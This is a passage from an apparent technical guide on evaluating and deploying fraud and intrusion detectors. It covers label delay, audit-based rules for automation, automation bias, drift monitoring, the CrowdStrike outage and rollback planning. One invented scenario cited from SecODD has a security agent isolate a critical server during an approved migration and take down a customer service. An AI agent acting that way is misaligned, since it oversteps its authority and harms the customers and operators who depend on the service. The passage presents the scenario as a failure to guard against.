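Suppose the example bank approves a 640-euro payment made with a stolen card on 3 March. The cardholder sees it on a statement in April and disputes it, so the bank learns of the fraud about five weeks after the payment. This wait is called the label delay. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), investigators' findings take minutes to days, while outside reports of fraud take days to weeks. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud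 detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat allows 60 days for disputes to come in before using a month's payments to build a model.

If the bank refuses the payment, no money moves and nobody has anything to dispute. An honest customer might complain, but might also just try another card, as a thief would. The bank may therefore never learn whether the payment was genuine. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the detector's own decisions determine which outcomes become known. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses the same problem in criminal justice, where the data for judging a new system come from decisions made under the old one.

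Without those outcomes, the bank doesn't know how much fraud it stopped, so it can't calculate the precision of its refusals or its recall. If it retrains without the refused payments, the new training data contains few examples of the frauds that the current model catches best. In Manapat's example, a model trained this way a year later does much worse than the first, even with the same method and the same amount of data. If the bank instead labels every refused payment as fraud, it mislabels the legitimate ones, and *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) warns that successive models then learn from noisy labels.

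### Letting a few suspicious payments through

Manapat's remedy is to let through a small random share of the payments that the model would refuse, and wait to see which ones customers dispute. In his invented example, a model scores a million payments and would refuse 100,000 of them. The company lets through 5% of those, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Since the company let through one in 20, about 80,000 of the 100,000 would be fraudulent, which gives a precision of 80%. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below the threshold for refusal, so recall is about 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

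The same weights can be used in training, where each released payment counts 20 times. Manapat also recommends releasing more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few of those with the highest scores. Each payment's weight is then one divided by its own chance of release.

This would be cheap for the example bank. At its high threshold, the detector refuses about 1,599 payments a day, of which 600 are frauds and 999 are genuine. Releasing 1% of them for four weeks gives about 450 payments with known outcomes, enough to measure precision to within about 4.5 percentage points. Roughly 170 of those are frauds, which cost 34,000 euros at 200 euros each. The detector saves the bank about 70,000 euros a day at this threshold, so the sample costs about half a day's savings. For large bank transfers, a single released fraud could cost more than the entire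 sample, so the bank would do better to hold the transfer and telephone the customer.

### From shadow mode to automatic action

Engineers usually give a new model control in stages. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes shadow mode as the usual first step. A canary release can follow, where the model handles a small share of the traffic and gets more if early results are good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that full release should wait until the organisation has tested its monitoring and rollback procedure. Detectors also need a stage in which people act on the alerts.

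| Stage | What the bank can learn | What it still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The number of flags on live payments and, once disputes arrive, how many of the detector's refusals would have been right | How customers, staff and fraudsters react |
| People review the flags | How long a review takes, and how often reviewers disagree with the detector | The outcome of payments that reviewers refuse |
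| The detector acts alone on a small share of cards | Complaints, lost customers and fraud losses, compared with the other cards | Rare failures, and what fraudsters do once every card has the new detector |
| The detector acts alone on all cards | The effects at full scale | The outcome of refused payments, apart from any random sample the bank releases |

Shadow mode is the only stage at which the bank learns what happened to nearly all the payments that the new detector would have refused (the existing rules still refuse some of them), so those outcomes are worth waiting for. A four-week trial followed by 60 days for disputes takes about three months. A bank that decides on the last day of the trial loses much of the information that the trial could have provided.

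For the limited release, the bank could pick 5% of its cards at random. Each day the detector would then stop about 30 frauds and refuse about 50 genuine payments, so after four weeks the bank would know how some 1,400 wrong refusals affected complaints and card use. The bank should pick cards rather than individual payments, because otherwise a thief could repeat a refused payment, which would probably fall outside the 5% the second time.

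### Approve, review or block

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, asks when the evidence from past payments is good enough to let a detector act alone on new ones. Deng treats the detector's score as fixed and uses two thresholds to divide payments into approve, review and block regions. Some merchants already work this way. One described by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, automatically approves 82.1% of its transactions and declines 3.2%.

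The risk of automatic approval is the share of approved payments that are fraudulent, and the risk of automatic blocking is the share of blocked payments that are genuine. The organisation sets a limit for each. Both risks are shares of the payments approved or blocked, so they differ from recall, which is a share of all fraudulent payments, and from the false-positive rate, which is a share of all genuine payments.

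To estimate the risks, the organisation audits payments at random, giving each the same known chance of selection, say 10%. If investigators chose the cases themselves, the errors they found would not represent the whole region. Auditing a payment in the middle region adds no work because somebody reviews it anyway, but auditing an automatically approved payment takes up a reviewer's time, and the result may arrive days later.

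Deng then proves that these audits cannot establish today's risk on their own. Two banks could have identical records up to this moment, including every score and every label that has arrived, and use the same rule to decide whether the detector may approve a certain group of today's payments. Suppose all the payments in that group are genuine at one bank and fraudulent at the other. Today's labels have not arrived, so the rule has the same inputs at both banks and gives the same decision. If it approves the payments, its risk is zero at one bank and 100% at the other. A rule that approves them therefore cannot guarantee any risk limit below 100% at both banks. More history doesn't help, because the two banks' histories are identical.

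A bank that rules out a jump from almost no fraud to nothing but fraud is making an assumption about how fast risk can change, even though such a jump is far-fetched. Deng's method requires the bank to state that assumption as a number.

### An allowance for the age of the evidence

Let L be the largest rise in risk per day that the bank is prepared to assume. The detector may act alone on a region only if

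upper bound on the audited risk + L × average age of the audits ≤ risk limit

The upper bound accounts for chance variation in the sample. The bank has to choose L before looking at the audit errors, because otherwise it could pick whichever value lets the detector pass.

One of Deng's decision records shows the rule applied to online payments, with a limit of 2% fraud among approved payments. The bank had 6,643 audits, on average 15.2 days old, with 85 frauds (1.28%), which gave an upper bound of 1.906%. With L at zero, the detector passed. It approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments, and people decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones. In fact, 41 of the approved payments (1.48%) were fraudulent.

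Suppose the bank had assumed the risk could rise by 0.02 percentage points a day, which is 1% of the limit. The allowance would be 0.02 × 15.2, or about 0.30 points, and the total would be 2.21%, which is over the limit. The bank would have to use a lower threshold and send more payments to reviewers.

### How many clean audits are enough

The smallest possible sample is one with no errors at all. If a is the risk limit, r the allowance for age and d the permitted probability of approving an unsafe region, the number of clean audits needed is

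n = log(d) / log(1 − (a − r)), rounded up

The number of audits, n, is set in the same way as the number of attacks behind a recall claim. It must be large enough that a region whose risk is exactly a − r has at most a probability d of producing n clean audits in a row. With a limit of 0.1%, a 5% error probability and no allowance, n is 2,995. An allowance of 0.05% doubles n to 5,990. If the allowance is as large as the limit, no number of audits is enough.

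These counts are for a single test. A bank that tries 40 thresholds every day gives unsafe ones many chances to look clean by luck. With just 20 independent tests of unsafe regions, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Deng therefore divides the 5% among all the tests. On the t-th date, with J candidate thresholds for each of the two actions, one test gets

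6d / (π² × t² × 2J)

The shares shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds d, however long the bank continues. The table applies this to 40 thresholds per action and a limit of 0.1%.

| | Clean audits with no allowance | Clean audits with an allowance of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| First day of daily testing | 7,872 | 15,747 |
| Thirtieth day | 14,671 | 29,349 |

The bank can collect more audits by looking further back, but older audits raise the average age, which increases the allowance. Safe regions will also often fail. If the true risk is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of 2,995 clean audits in a row is only 22%. Deng's full rule permits some errors but requires a larger sample.

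A limit of 0.1% would be useless at the example bank. Only 0.1% of its payments are fraudulent, so it could meet the limit by approving everything. At its middle threshold, about 0.02% of the payments that pass are frauds. A limit of 0.03% would make more sense, and a single test would then need 9,985 clean audits.

### Results on four datasets

Deng tested the method on online payments (IEEE-CIS), the two days of European card payments from 2013, Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++) and synthetic applications for bank accounts. The limit on fraud among approved cases was 0.1% for the European card payments and 2% for the other datasets. The table gives the share of cases the detector could handle alone. Each column is for a different assumed rise in risk per period, as a fraction of the risk limit.

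| Data (length of a period) | No rise | 1% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (one day) | 84.4% | 53.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |
| European cards (one hour) | 67.4% | 40.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Bitcoin (one time step) | 81.3% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Synthetic accounts (one month) | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The detector can handle most online payments without human review or none of them, depending on an allowance whose true value nobody knows. Deng tried to estimate it from earlier data, but there were too few audits, and the upper bounds were 8 to 16 times the risk limit. In a simulation that set the allowance at half its true value, unsafe regions passed up to 61% of the time. If the allowance is set too high, almost no regions pass.

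Almost all of these automated decisions are approvals. Only the Bitcoin data provided enough evidence for automatic blocking, with genuine transactions limited to 5% of those blocked. These experiments don't support letting a bank's detector refuse card payments without human review.

Raising the audit rate can either reduce or increase the total review work. With a three-day label delay, people had to review 27.0% of online payments when the audit rate was 5%, 23.2% at 10%, 29.5% at 20% and 37.6% at 30%. With too few audits, the detector can't be cleared to approve many payments, and with too many, the audits themselves take up the reviewers' time. The workload can also rise well above its average. On the European card data, people reviewed 46% of payments on average but had to review all of them in the worst 5% of periods.

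The method failed a stress test that Deng had designed in advance using synthetic account data. The detector was supposed to lose all its authority when the assumed rise reached 10% of the limit each month, but it kept 99.2%. Deng concludes that no single rate of change can serve as a trigger everywhere and that each case depends on its own evidence. The published counts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that only 1.3% of the test applications were fraudulent, so approving all of them would have met the 2% limit. Anyone who sets such a limit should first compare it with the base rate of fraud.

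The audits and label delays were simulated. The main tests used a delay of three periods (three days for online payments and three hours for the European cards). If the bank had to wait 60 days for disputes, an assumed daily rise of 1% of the limit would use up 60% of the limit before any allowance for chance, and a daily rise of 1.7% would use up all of it. Faster audits, such as a text message to the customer, are therefore worth paying for. The guarantee is also based on the number of payments, not the amount of money. On the European card data, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved payments.

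Nobody in the experiments was trying to beat the detector, which is the biggest gap for a bank. The allowance is based on risk rising gradually, but an attacker can raise it suddenly. At the example bank's middle threshold, about 200 frauds a day get through. If a gang finds that 250-euro payments pass 60% of the time and sends 1,000 of them, missed frauds rise to about 800 within a day. An allowance big enough to cover that would rule out automatic approval at most sensible limits, so the bank also needs controls that work without the detector, such as a spending limit on each card.

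### Automatic response to intrusions

In intrusion detection, random audits can be used for one kind of decision, closing an alert without showing it to an analyst. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a model that the security company Sophos uses for this. It learns from analysts' past decisions and closes alerts that they would probably not have investigated. In six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Sophos still sends analysts a sample of the alerts that the model would have closed, including some from every category. It also keeps the model's closures out of the training data.

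The sample gave a false-negative rate of 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. In all but two of these cases, the same incident had raised other alerts that the model handled correctly. Labels arrive quickly here because most analysts' decisions take between 1 and 16 minutes, but each label is an analyst's opinion. Both missed incidents traced back to alerts that analysts had mislabelled, and customers later reported many such mistakes. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review, so an error made by both the analysts and the model could go unnoticed.

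A fixed rule can limit the damage from a model's mistakes. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) used one in a simulated company network. Every alert above a set risk score went straight to analysts, and a language model could close only some of the others. As a result, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output.

Random audits are impractical for traffic that never raises an alert, because only about one in a million flows passed by the example network's detector is malicious. To confirm a rate that low, Deng's formula requires about three million clean audits, which would take the operator's ten analysts 34 years.

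The audits for isolating a machine are possible but slow. If the operator accepts that 5% of isolations hit a harmless machine, a single test needs 59 correct isolations in a row. If the detector proposes two a week in shadow mode, the test takes nearly seven months, and the average audit is more than three months old by the end. Staged attacks cannot speed this up, because they show whether the detector catches attacks, not how often it isolates harmless machines.

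The argument for acting without that evidence is speed. In the earlier example, 900 megabytes left the accounts department in 50 minutes. If an analyst opens the alert after 20 minutes and takes 15 to decide, 630 megabytes have gone. If the detector cuts the connection after one minute, only 18 megabytes have gone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that requiring a person to approve each such action would only give the appearance of oversight, and that organisations would soon drop the requirement. It proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which actions the system may take and within what bounds. Each action has to be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, and people check the actions afterwards.

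*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system that acts alone only when it can undo the action. It prepares the commands for undoing the action and first tries the action on a simulated copy of the network. The simulation could show, for instance, that isolating a server would cut off the only machine that looks up internet addresses, but it can only show dependencies that someone has put into the copy. "Reversible" also needs a careful definition, because an operator can reconnect a web shop's server with one click, but the orders it missed during an hour offline may be lost for good.

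*SecODD* (2026) describes such a failure in an invented scenario. A security agent sees a critical server renaming large numbers of files, which is typical of ransomware, and isolates it. The renaming is part of an approved data migration, and isolating the server takes down a service that customers use. *SecODD* proposes requiring two independent signs of ransomware, reducing the agent's authority whenever it lacks information about planned changes, and suspending that authority after repeated mistakes on the same kind of machine.

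An operator could therefore grant authority action by action. The table gives one possible arrangement for the example network.

| Action | Cost if the detector is wrong | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Make a user log in again | A minute of one person's time | Act alone |
| Cut one connection to an unfamiliar address | A transfer that the user has to repeat | Act alone, up to a fixed number an hour |
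| Isolate an employee's laptop | Hours of one person's work | Act alone after two independent signs, with a check by an analyst within 15 minutes |
| Isolate a server that customers use | An outage | Act once a person confirms |
| Wipe a machine or delete records | Permanent loss, possibly of the evidence too | Act once a person confirms |

Without the hourly cap, an intruder could shut down the company by setting off the detector's response on many laptops at once, for instance by imitating ransomware.

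### Whether reviewers correct the detector or defer to it

Deng's middle region and the "act once a person confirms" level both rely on a reviewer to notice when the detector is wrong. In the most relevant experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues gave real transactions from the merchant's review queue to the three professional fraud analysts who worked on it. About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's score, or the data with the score and an explanation of it.

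| | Data only | Data and score |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Genuine payments wrongly declined | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Average time per decision | 79 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Cases passed to a senior analyst | 5.9% | 2.2% |

The score made the analysts faster and reduced their false alarms, but they still missed about half the frauds. Monetary losses did not fall appreciably. Explanations made the analysts more confident but did not improve their decisions, and two of the three explanation methods tested made them significantly slower. The exact figures are not very reliable because there were only three analysts, and they saw the versions in a fixed order.

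Still, Deng's guarantee depends on every audit result being correct. If reviewers recognise only half of the frauds they audit, 2,995 clean audits support a limit of 0.2% rather than 0.1%. Audits should therefore use better evidence than an ordinary review, such as a call to the cardholder.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, and its measured size varies widely. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgement because of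 wrong AI advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so that percentage understates how often wrong advice led pathologists to abandon a correct judgement.

Expertise and motivation seem to help people resist wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies with strong effects used paid online workers who had little reason to be careful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected the AI's mistakes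 less often when a correction took extra work. A fraud team creates the same problem if its software requires a form to overrule the detector but only one click to agree.

There is little direct evidence on security analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that there are few studies of how signals of trust affect their decisions to escalate an alert. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) observed analysts at a university's security centre who used an AI assistant to gather evidence and draft reports. The analysts reused its output in more than 90% of cases. They may have done so because the output was good or because they had stopped checking it, and the study had no controlled comparison to show which.

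At the example bank, reviewers' ability to tell fraudulent payments from genuine ones would make a large difference. Suppose reviewers must confirm each of the 1,599 daily refusals at the high threshold, which is slightly more than the bank's twenty investigators can handle. If they confirm 90% of the flags whether or not the payment is fraudulent, the bank refuses 899 genuine payments a day instead of 999 and lets 60 more frauds through. If they confirm 90% of the frauds but only 20% of the genuine payments, the bank refuses about 200 genuine payments a day.

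The bank can test which kind of reviewers it has before it relies on them. It can hide the score in a random tenth of cases and compare those decisions with the ones made when reviewers see the score. It can also mix in past payments whose outcome it knows, some with deliberately wrong scores, and stop any resulting decision from reaching a customer. With 200 genuine payments that have high scores, it can estimate the share of false alarms that reviewers overrule, to within about seven percentage points. It should repeat the test at the end of a long shift and in the busiest week of the year.

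## Watch for decay after launch and prepare to withdraw the detector

A detector that passed every test before launch can get worse without any change to the model, because the events it scores change. How fast this happens is hard to predict. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) describes a detector that held its detection rate for nine months with a frozen threshold. At the same threshold, it missed about half the malware from a new source. The language models inside it were released after the malware from those nine months, and their training data may have included information about it, so the steady detection rate is weaker evidence than the misses on the new source.

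### Four causes of decay

The delays below are rough estimates for the example bank.

| Cause | Example | Earliest signal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate behaviour changes | Customers start booking holidays through a new app | More flags, and more customers who confirm that a flagged payment was theirs | Hours to days |
| A new kind of attack | A phone scam persuades customers to hand over their card details | Disputes over payments that passed | Days to weeks |
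| Attackers adapt to the detector | Fraudsters discover that 250-euro payments often pass | Refused payments followed by smaller ones on the same card, and scores that crowd just below the threshold | Hours for the attempts, weeks for the disputes that confirm them |
| A broken data feed | A supplier starts sending amounts in cents instead of euros | Missing, late or impossible values | Minutes |

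An operator may never learn of a new attack on its network, so after launch it has to keep staging attacks to test the detector. Suppose it stages 20 different attacks a month and investigates whenever the detector catches 15 or fewer. If the detector still had 90% recall, the operator would investigate needlessly in about 4% of months. If recall had dropped to 60%, the operator would notice within the first month about 95% of the time.

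An alarm about changed inputs does not identify the cause. If the bank's average payment falls by a third overnight, a supermarket chain may be holding a sale, a gang may be testing stolen cards with small purchases, or the feed may have lost all payments from one large shop. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of monitoring and argues that engineers need information from outside the model to tell such cases apart. Useful sources include the time of the feed's last update, its error logs and a calendar of business events.

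The bank should wait for the sale to end, write a rule against the gang and repair the feed. Retraining the detector at every alarm would be a mistake, because the new version might learn from broken records or from payments that a fraudster had planted.

### How drift monitors work

Input monitors compare recent events with a reference period. A common measure in finance is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides a feature or the detector's score into ranges and calculates

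PSI = sum over all ranges of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

where p is a range's share of events in the reference period and q is its share now. Suppose payments under 20 euros fall from 50% to 40% of the total, those between 20 and 100 euros rise from 40% to 45%, and larger ones rise from 10% to 15%. The PSI is about 0.05. Many firms treat 0.2 as the sign of a significant shift, though this is a convention with no known error rate. Other monitors track how confident the model is, or the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions.

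Outcome monitors count errors once labels arrive. At its middle threshold, the example bank's detector misses an average of 200 frauds a day. If frauds were independent, this count would have a standard deviation of about 14, so the bank could set an alarm at 242, three standard deviations above the average. Real frauds come in clusters, so the bank should check that limit against its own records.

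A rise in missed frauds does not always mean that recall has fallen. If fraud attempts double and recall stays at 80%, both missed and caught frauds double. The bank can see the rise in caught frauds quickly if it texts customers about flagged payments.

### What a 30-day label delay costs

Suppose the detector's recall drops from 80% to 60% on 1 June, and the bank learns of every missed fraud exactly 30 days after the payment. The detector then misses 400 frauds a day instead of 200. The disputes that arrive in June all concern payments made in May, so their number looks normal. On 1 July the bank receives the disputes for 1 June and sees the jump. By then the detector has missed 6,000 additional frauds, which cost 1.2 million euros at 200 euros each.

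Each further day costs 40,000 euros. If the bank releases a repaired version on 8 July, it also has to wait until 7 August for the first disputes that show whether the repair worked.

In practice, disputes over a day's payments arrive gradually, and the bank can use the early ones. If a tenth of them normally arrive within five days, the payments of 1 June would have produced about 40 disputes by 6 June instead of the usual 20. That increase is enough to raise an alarm after about 1,000 additional frauds rather than 6,000. The bank must compare counts taken the same number of days after payment, because the total for any recent day is incomplete. The comparison can fail if the new fraud targets people who rarely read their statements.

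### Why stable scores can hide missed fraud

During June, the bank's score monitor would show almost no change, because two hundred frauds are too few among a million payments to shift the overall distribution noticeably. The detector flagged 5,795 payments a day before the drop and 5,595 after it, a fall of 3.5%, and an ordinary weekend could cause a larger change. With only two score ranges, flagged and passed, the PSI is 0.000007. Finer ranges would raise it, but it would stay far below 0.2.

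In pure concept drift, events look the same as before but a different share of them are malicious, so there is no change in the inputs to detect. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) used 590,540 online payments to test monitors that need no labels. It trained a simple model on the first 30 days of data, then used three kinds of monitor to check the next five 30-day periods for changes in the features, the scores and the model's uncertainty.

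When Solozobov added noise to three features, the monitors detected the change in all five periods, whether or not he also changed some labels. When he changed only the labels, the monitors detected nothing in any period, because they never read the labels. The table gives the model's F1 in the last period beside the monitors' result.

| Change | F1 in the last period | Detected by the monitors |
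|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | – |
| Noisy features | 0.123 | Yes |
| Changed labels | 0.008 | No |

The monitors reacted strongly to a change that did little harm but missed the one that sharply reduced the model's F1 score. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger, since Solozobov relabelled frauds as legitimate, and much of the drop in F1 comes from having fewer frauds left to find. But the monitors would also miss a change in the other direction, where payments that look ordinary turn out to be fraud. His detection test also compared each altered period with an unaltered copy, which a bank would not have.

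The study's main product is a score for the quality of the evidence about a detector. Even without drift, the score fell below its pass mark of 0.5 by day 60, mostly because it discounts old evidence, much as Deng allows for the age of audits.

Label-free monitors can also raise too many alarms. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tested four monitors on a credit model trained on loans from 2008. Two had triggered by 2009 and all four by 2012, before Solozobov had tampered with anything. From then on, the combined alarm was at its maximum and could not register further damage, although the underlying measurements still moved. This stress test updated neither the model nor the reference period, and a bank that updates both would have less trouble. Changing up to a quarter of the labels again had no effect on any monitor.

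Solozobov recommends regular labelled audits and a second model to cover the blind spot. Auditing passed payments at random would be expensive for the example bank. Only about one in 5,000 is normally fraudulent, so the bank would have to text 100,000 customers to find 20 frauds, or 40 after the drop. Texting customers whose payments score just below the threshold should find more, because fraudsters who have adapted to the detector probably keep their payments in that range. A second model trained on different features might also score such payments differently from the first.

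### Setting uncertain cases aside

A detector can withhold decisions on individual events unlike those it learned from, instead of looking for a shift across all events. Transcend, a 2017 system, does this with a second calculation after the model has chosen a label. When the model labels an app legitimate, Transcend measures how badly the app fits that class and compares it with past legitimate apps. If only 8 of 1,000 fit as badly or worse, the app's p-value is 0.008. When the p-value is below the threshold for legitimate apps, Transcend rejects the decision and sends the app to a person or another system.

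This differs from rejecting scores near the model's own threshold, because a model can be very confident about an event unlike anything it has seen. The original method had to retrain the model once for every training example. In *Transcending TRANSCEND*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) replaced this with versions that need only a few retrainings. They evaluated these on about 259,000 Android apps, training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the following 48 months. Without rejection, F1 averaged between 0.44 and 0.48 over the test period. On the apps left after rejection, it averaged between 0.76 and 0.95, depending on the version.

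With two of the versions, F1 among the rejected apps was zero, which shows only that the model recognised none of the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues conclude that the model would have misclassified every rejected app, but F1 ignores legitimate apps that the model correctly passes.

The versions rejected an average of about 26 apps a day, roughly a fifth of the total, although the target was at most 15%. A rising rejection rate is a warning sign that can be measured without labels. But rejecting a fifth of the bank's payments would produce 200,000 cases a day, and its investigators can review only 1,440. The bank could therefore send them at most 0.14% of payments as uncertain, and the network's analysts could review an even smaller share of flows. Both organisations need a response that takes less staff time for most rejected cases, such as a text message or a second login.

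*DRMD* (2025) trains a malware detector to accept, flag or reject each file as it arrives, then uses the rejected files for retraining. *FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies Transcend's approach to network traffic and retrains the model when too many decisions look unreliable. On a test network of ten smart devices, all versions had an F1 above 0.999, including one that never retrained, which suggests that the new traffic was too easy to show whether retraining helps. The attacks were mostly floods of traffic, and retraining relied on recent labels, which a real operator may not have.

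Attackers can also target the rejection step. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that altered malware could evade a classifier and a drift detector together, although with some designs larger alterations made the malware stand out more.

### Whether a detector can adapt and also resist attack

Frequent updates help with decay, but a detector that keeps up with new malware may still be easy to evade. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests this on a neural network that turns each Windows program into an image. Every month, the network trains on a fixed set of old malware and 500 newly labelled files. A second network learns to distinguish old files from new ones using the first network's internal signals. The first is trained to make this as difficult as possible,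 so that what it learned from old malware also applies to new malware.

The data covered March to December 2024. Li and colleagues updated the detector with one month's files and tested it on the next month's, five times. Between 27% and 50% of the malware families in each month had not appeared in the month before. They compared nine versions of the detector, one without a defence and eight trained on altered files, at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

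They used two attacks. In one, the attacker had full knowledge of the model and changed the image's pixels by up to 2 or 8 steps on a scale of 255. In the other, the attacker knew only the detector's score and rewrote the program's instructions without changing what the program does. The table shows five-month averages for five of the nine versions.

| Training | Success of the larger pixel attack | Success of the rewriting attack | Malware caught when nobody attacks | Hours per update |
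|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Small pixel changes to old and new files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Larger pixel changes to old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| Rewritten new malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Rewritten old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training on small pixel changes cut the success of an equally small attack to 3.2%, but gave little protection against the larger one. Training on pixel changes did not reliably protect against rewriting attacks, nor did training on rewritten malware reliably protect against pixel attacks. The least burdensome useful defence was to train on rewritten copies of only the new malware, which more than halved the success of the rewriting attack with almost no loss in detection. Rewriting the old malware as well took 18 hours per update and made the detector miss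 more than two-thirds of ordinary malware.

The attack rates cover only malware that all nine versions had already caught, which was as few as 54 files in one test. These files are probably the easiest to detect, so the rates may be too low for malware in general. The pixel attack also shares a weakness with many experiments on network features, because nobody has to build a working program that matches the altered image. The rewriting attack is closer to what a criminal could do.

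These percentages come from images of Windows programs and can't be applied to payments or network traffic, but the reason for the failure to transfer also applies there. Training on altered events protects against alterations like those in the training set. The bank and the network operator should therefore train their detectors on the changes in their own threat models and repeat the evasion test after each major update. They should also measure how much this training reduces ordinary detection. If the bank lost 13 percentage points of recall, as the third version in the table did, it would miss 130 more frauds every day, whether or not anyone used the attack.

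### A faulty update that spread at once

An update can do more damage than slow decay. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection content to its software on customers' Windows computers. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, more than eight million devices crashed.

The failure involved hand-written patterns for recognising suspicious behaviour rather than a learned model; CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these patterns as separate from its AI models. The new patterns checked 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of a list in memory and crashed Windows. Earlier tests and updates had accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software had never needed to read it. The program that checked new content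 was also designed for 21 values.

CrowdStrike released its main software, including the AI models, in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that neither protection applied to the content update that caused the crashes. The company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, but withdrawal did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of machines were online. If the first stage had covered 1% of machines, roughly 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these updates in stages, with a waiting period at each stage, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

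A bank or network operator should therefore stage changes to thresholds, rules and feature software as carefully as changes to the model. A threshold change takes an afternoon but can refuse as many honest customers as a bad model. Testing a change on 1% of cards for a few hours will reveal crashes and a surge in refusals, but not a rise in missed fraud, because disputes arrive weeks later. Until then, the old version should keep scoring transactions without affecting decisions, so that the bank can compare both versions on the same disputes.

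### A withdrawal plan

Withdrawing a detector can mean limiting what it is allowed to do rather than switching it off. If the bank's detector drops to 60% recall, it still stops 600 frauds a day, worth 120,000 euros. Switching it off would let more fraud through unless the old rules stopped as many cases. If wrong refusals surge, however, the detector itself is causing the harm. The plan should specify in advance which powers to remove in each case.

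The numbers below are invented. The bank would set its own from past data before launch, because staff under pressure can otherwise always find a reason to wait another day.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|
| An important feature is missing from more than 1% of payments for five minutes | The software switches to rules that do not need that feature | The feed works normally for a day |
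| Refusals in one hour are more than double the usual number for that hour | The detector stops refusing payments, and the bank holds them and texts the customers | Staff have found the cause, and the replies show that precision is within its limit |
| More than 242 missed frauds among one day's payments | The detector keeps running, while the bank lowers spending limits and writes temporary rules | A new version passes the tests that the original had to pass |
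| A new version makes many more wrong refusals than the old one on the same payments | The bank returns to the old version | Staff have corrected the new version and it starts again at the first stage |

The bank holds payments under the second trigger because an attacker might set it off deliberately. If the bank approved every payment instead, a gang could send a few thousand obvious frauds to force the detector's withdrawal and then get further frauds through.

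Going back to an earlier model helps after a bad update, or if someone has contaminated the latest training data. It helps little against a new kind of fraud, which the earlier model will probably miss too, or when a feed that both models use is broken. The bank has to keep the old model's threshold and feature software along with the model, and run it regularly on live payments to make sure it still works. It also has to update its fallback rules and test them regularly on live payments, because rules that nobody has updated for two years may refuse payments at shops that are now popular, or send investigators more alerts than they can read.

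On every shift, one named person should be able to stop the detector's automatic actions immediately, without asking a committee or the team that built it. A second person should have to agree before they resume. The organisation should practise stopping them at night and at weekends, and measure how long it takes. Stopping new actions does not reverse earlier ones, so the plan has to specify who will unfreeze cards, reconnect machines and tell the people affected.

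## Test language models and agents that investigate alerts

Security and fraud teams are starting to put a language model between a detector's score and the decision about what to do. The model can classify the alert, summarise it, look up related records, and recommend closing the case or passing it on. Developers usually call the model an agent if it chooses its own searches and actions step by step.

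### What agents do with an alert

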